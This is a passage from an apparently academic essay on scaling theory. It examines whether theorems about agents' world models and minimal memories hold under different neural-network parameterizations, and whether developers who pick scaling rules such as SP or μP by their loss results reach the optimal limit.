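These theorems replace the first two premises with a testable condition. One can measure a model's performance without knowing which limit its family approaches, although calculating its regret also requires knowing how well the best agent would do. Parameterization still matters indirectly, because it influences how large a model must be to perform well enough for the theorems to apply.

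But these conclusions reveal less about what goes on inside a system. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior contains a model of its environment, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. If a network in the kernel regime met their conditions, it would contain a world model in this sense, even though training had left its hidden features unchanged from random initialization.

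Nayebi comes closer to describing internal structure, with a result on when two agents must have equivalent memories. The result requires both agents' regret to approach zero on the same tests, so it assumes a limit in performance rather than size. A family of models whose loss levels off above the optimum may never reach that limit. The agents' memories must also be minimal, meaning that they make only the distinctions the tests reward. Good performance doesn't ensure this, because an agent can store any amount of irrelevant detail without increasing its regret. Even when both conditions hold, the memories match only up to a change of code, so one agent might store a direction as an angle and the other as a pair of coordinates.

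### If developers choose the scaling rule by its results

The best reply on behalf of the original argument is that developers can switch scaling rules. If progress under rule A stalls near a loss of 2.0, they will look for something better and move to rule B. The relevant floor is then the lowest among all the rules anyone finds, which could be much closer to the optimum than the floor of a given rule. On this view, competition improves the parameterization as it improves other parts of the system, and forecasters don't need to know which limit applies to predict the results of scaling.

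Developers behave somewhat like this. They have moved from constant learning rates to rates tuned at each size, and some have adopted μP or changed how they scale with depth. Kalra and Barkeshli found small gaps when data grew with the model, which also suggests that several stable recipes reach about the same loss.

Still, a developer has to notice that the other rule is better. In the invented example, rule B is worse by 0.3 at width 400, where experiments take little compute, and becomes better only above 2,500. Someone who compares the two rules on small models will choose A and then see the loss fall at every size, with no sign that B is better at large widths. Extrapolating both curves would reveal the mistake, but only if the measurements were precise enough to estimate the floors. Developers also want things besides a low loss, such as a model that is cheap to run. And the lowest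 floor anyone has found may still lie above the optimum.

The reply supports claims about performance much better than claims about what large models are like inside, which are often the reason for studying the optimum. Choosing rules by their results favors whatever lowers the loss, and very different networks can have almost the same loss. In the largest models of Everett and colleagues, for example, SP with separate learning rates for each layer came within about 1% of μP's loss, although only SP's logits should eventually grow without bound. A theorem about the features or logits of one of these limits doesn't carry over to the other, and a developer who compares only their losses can't tell which theorem applies.
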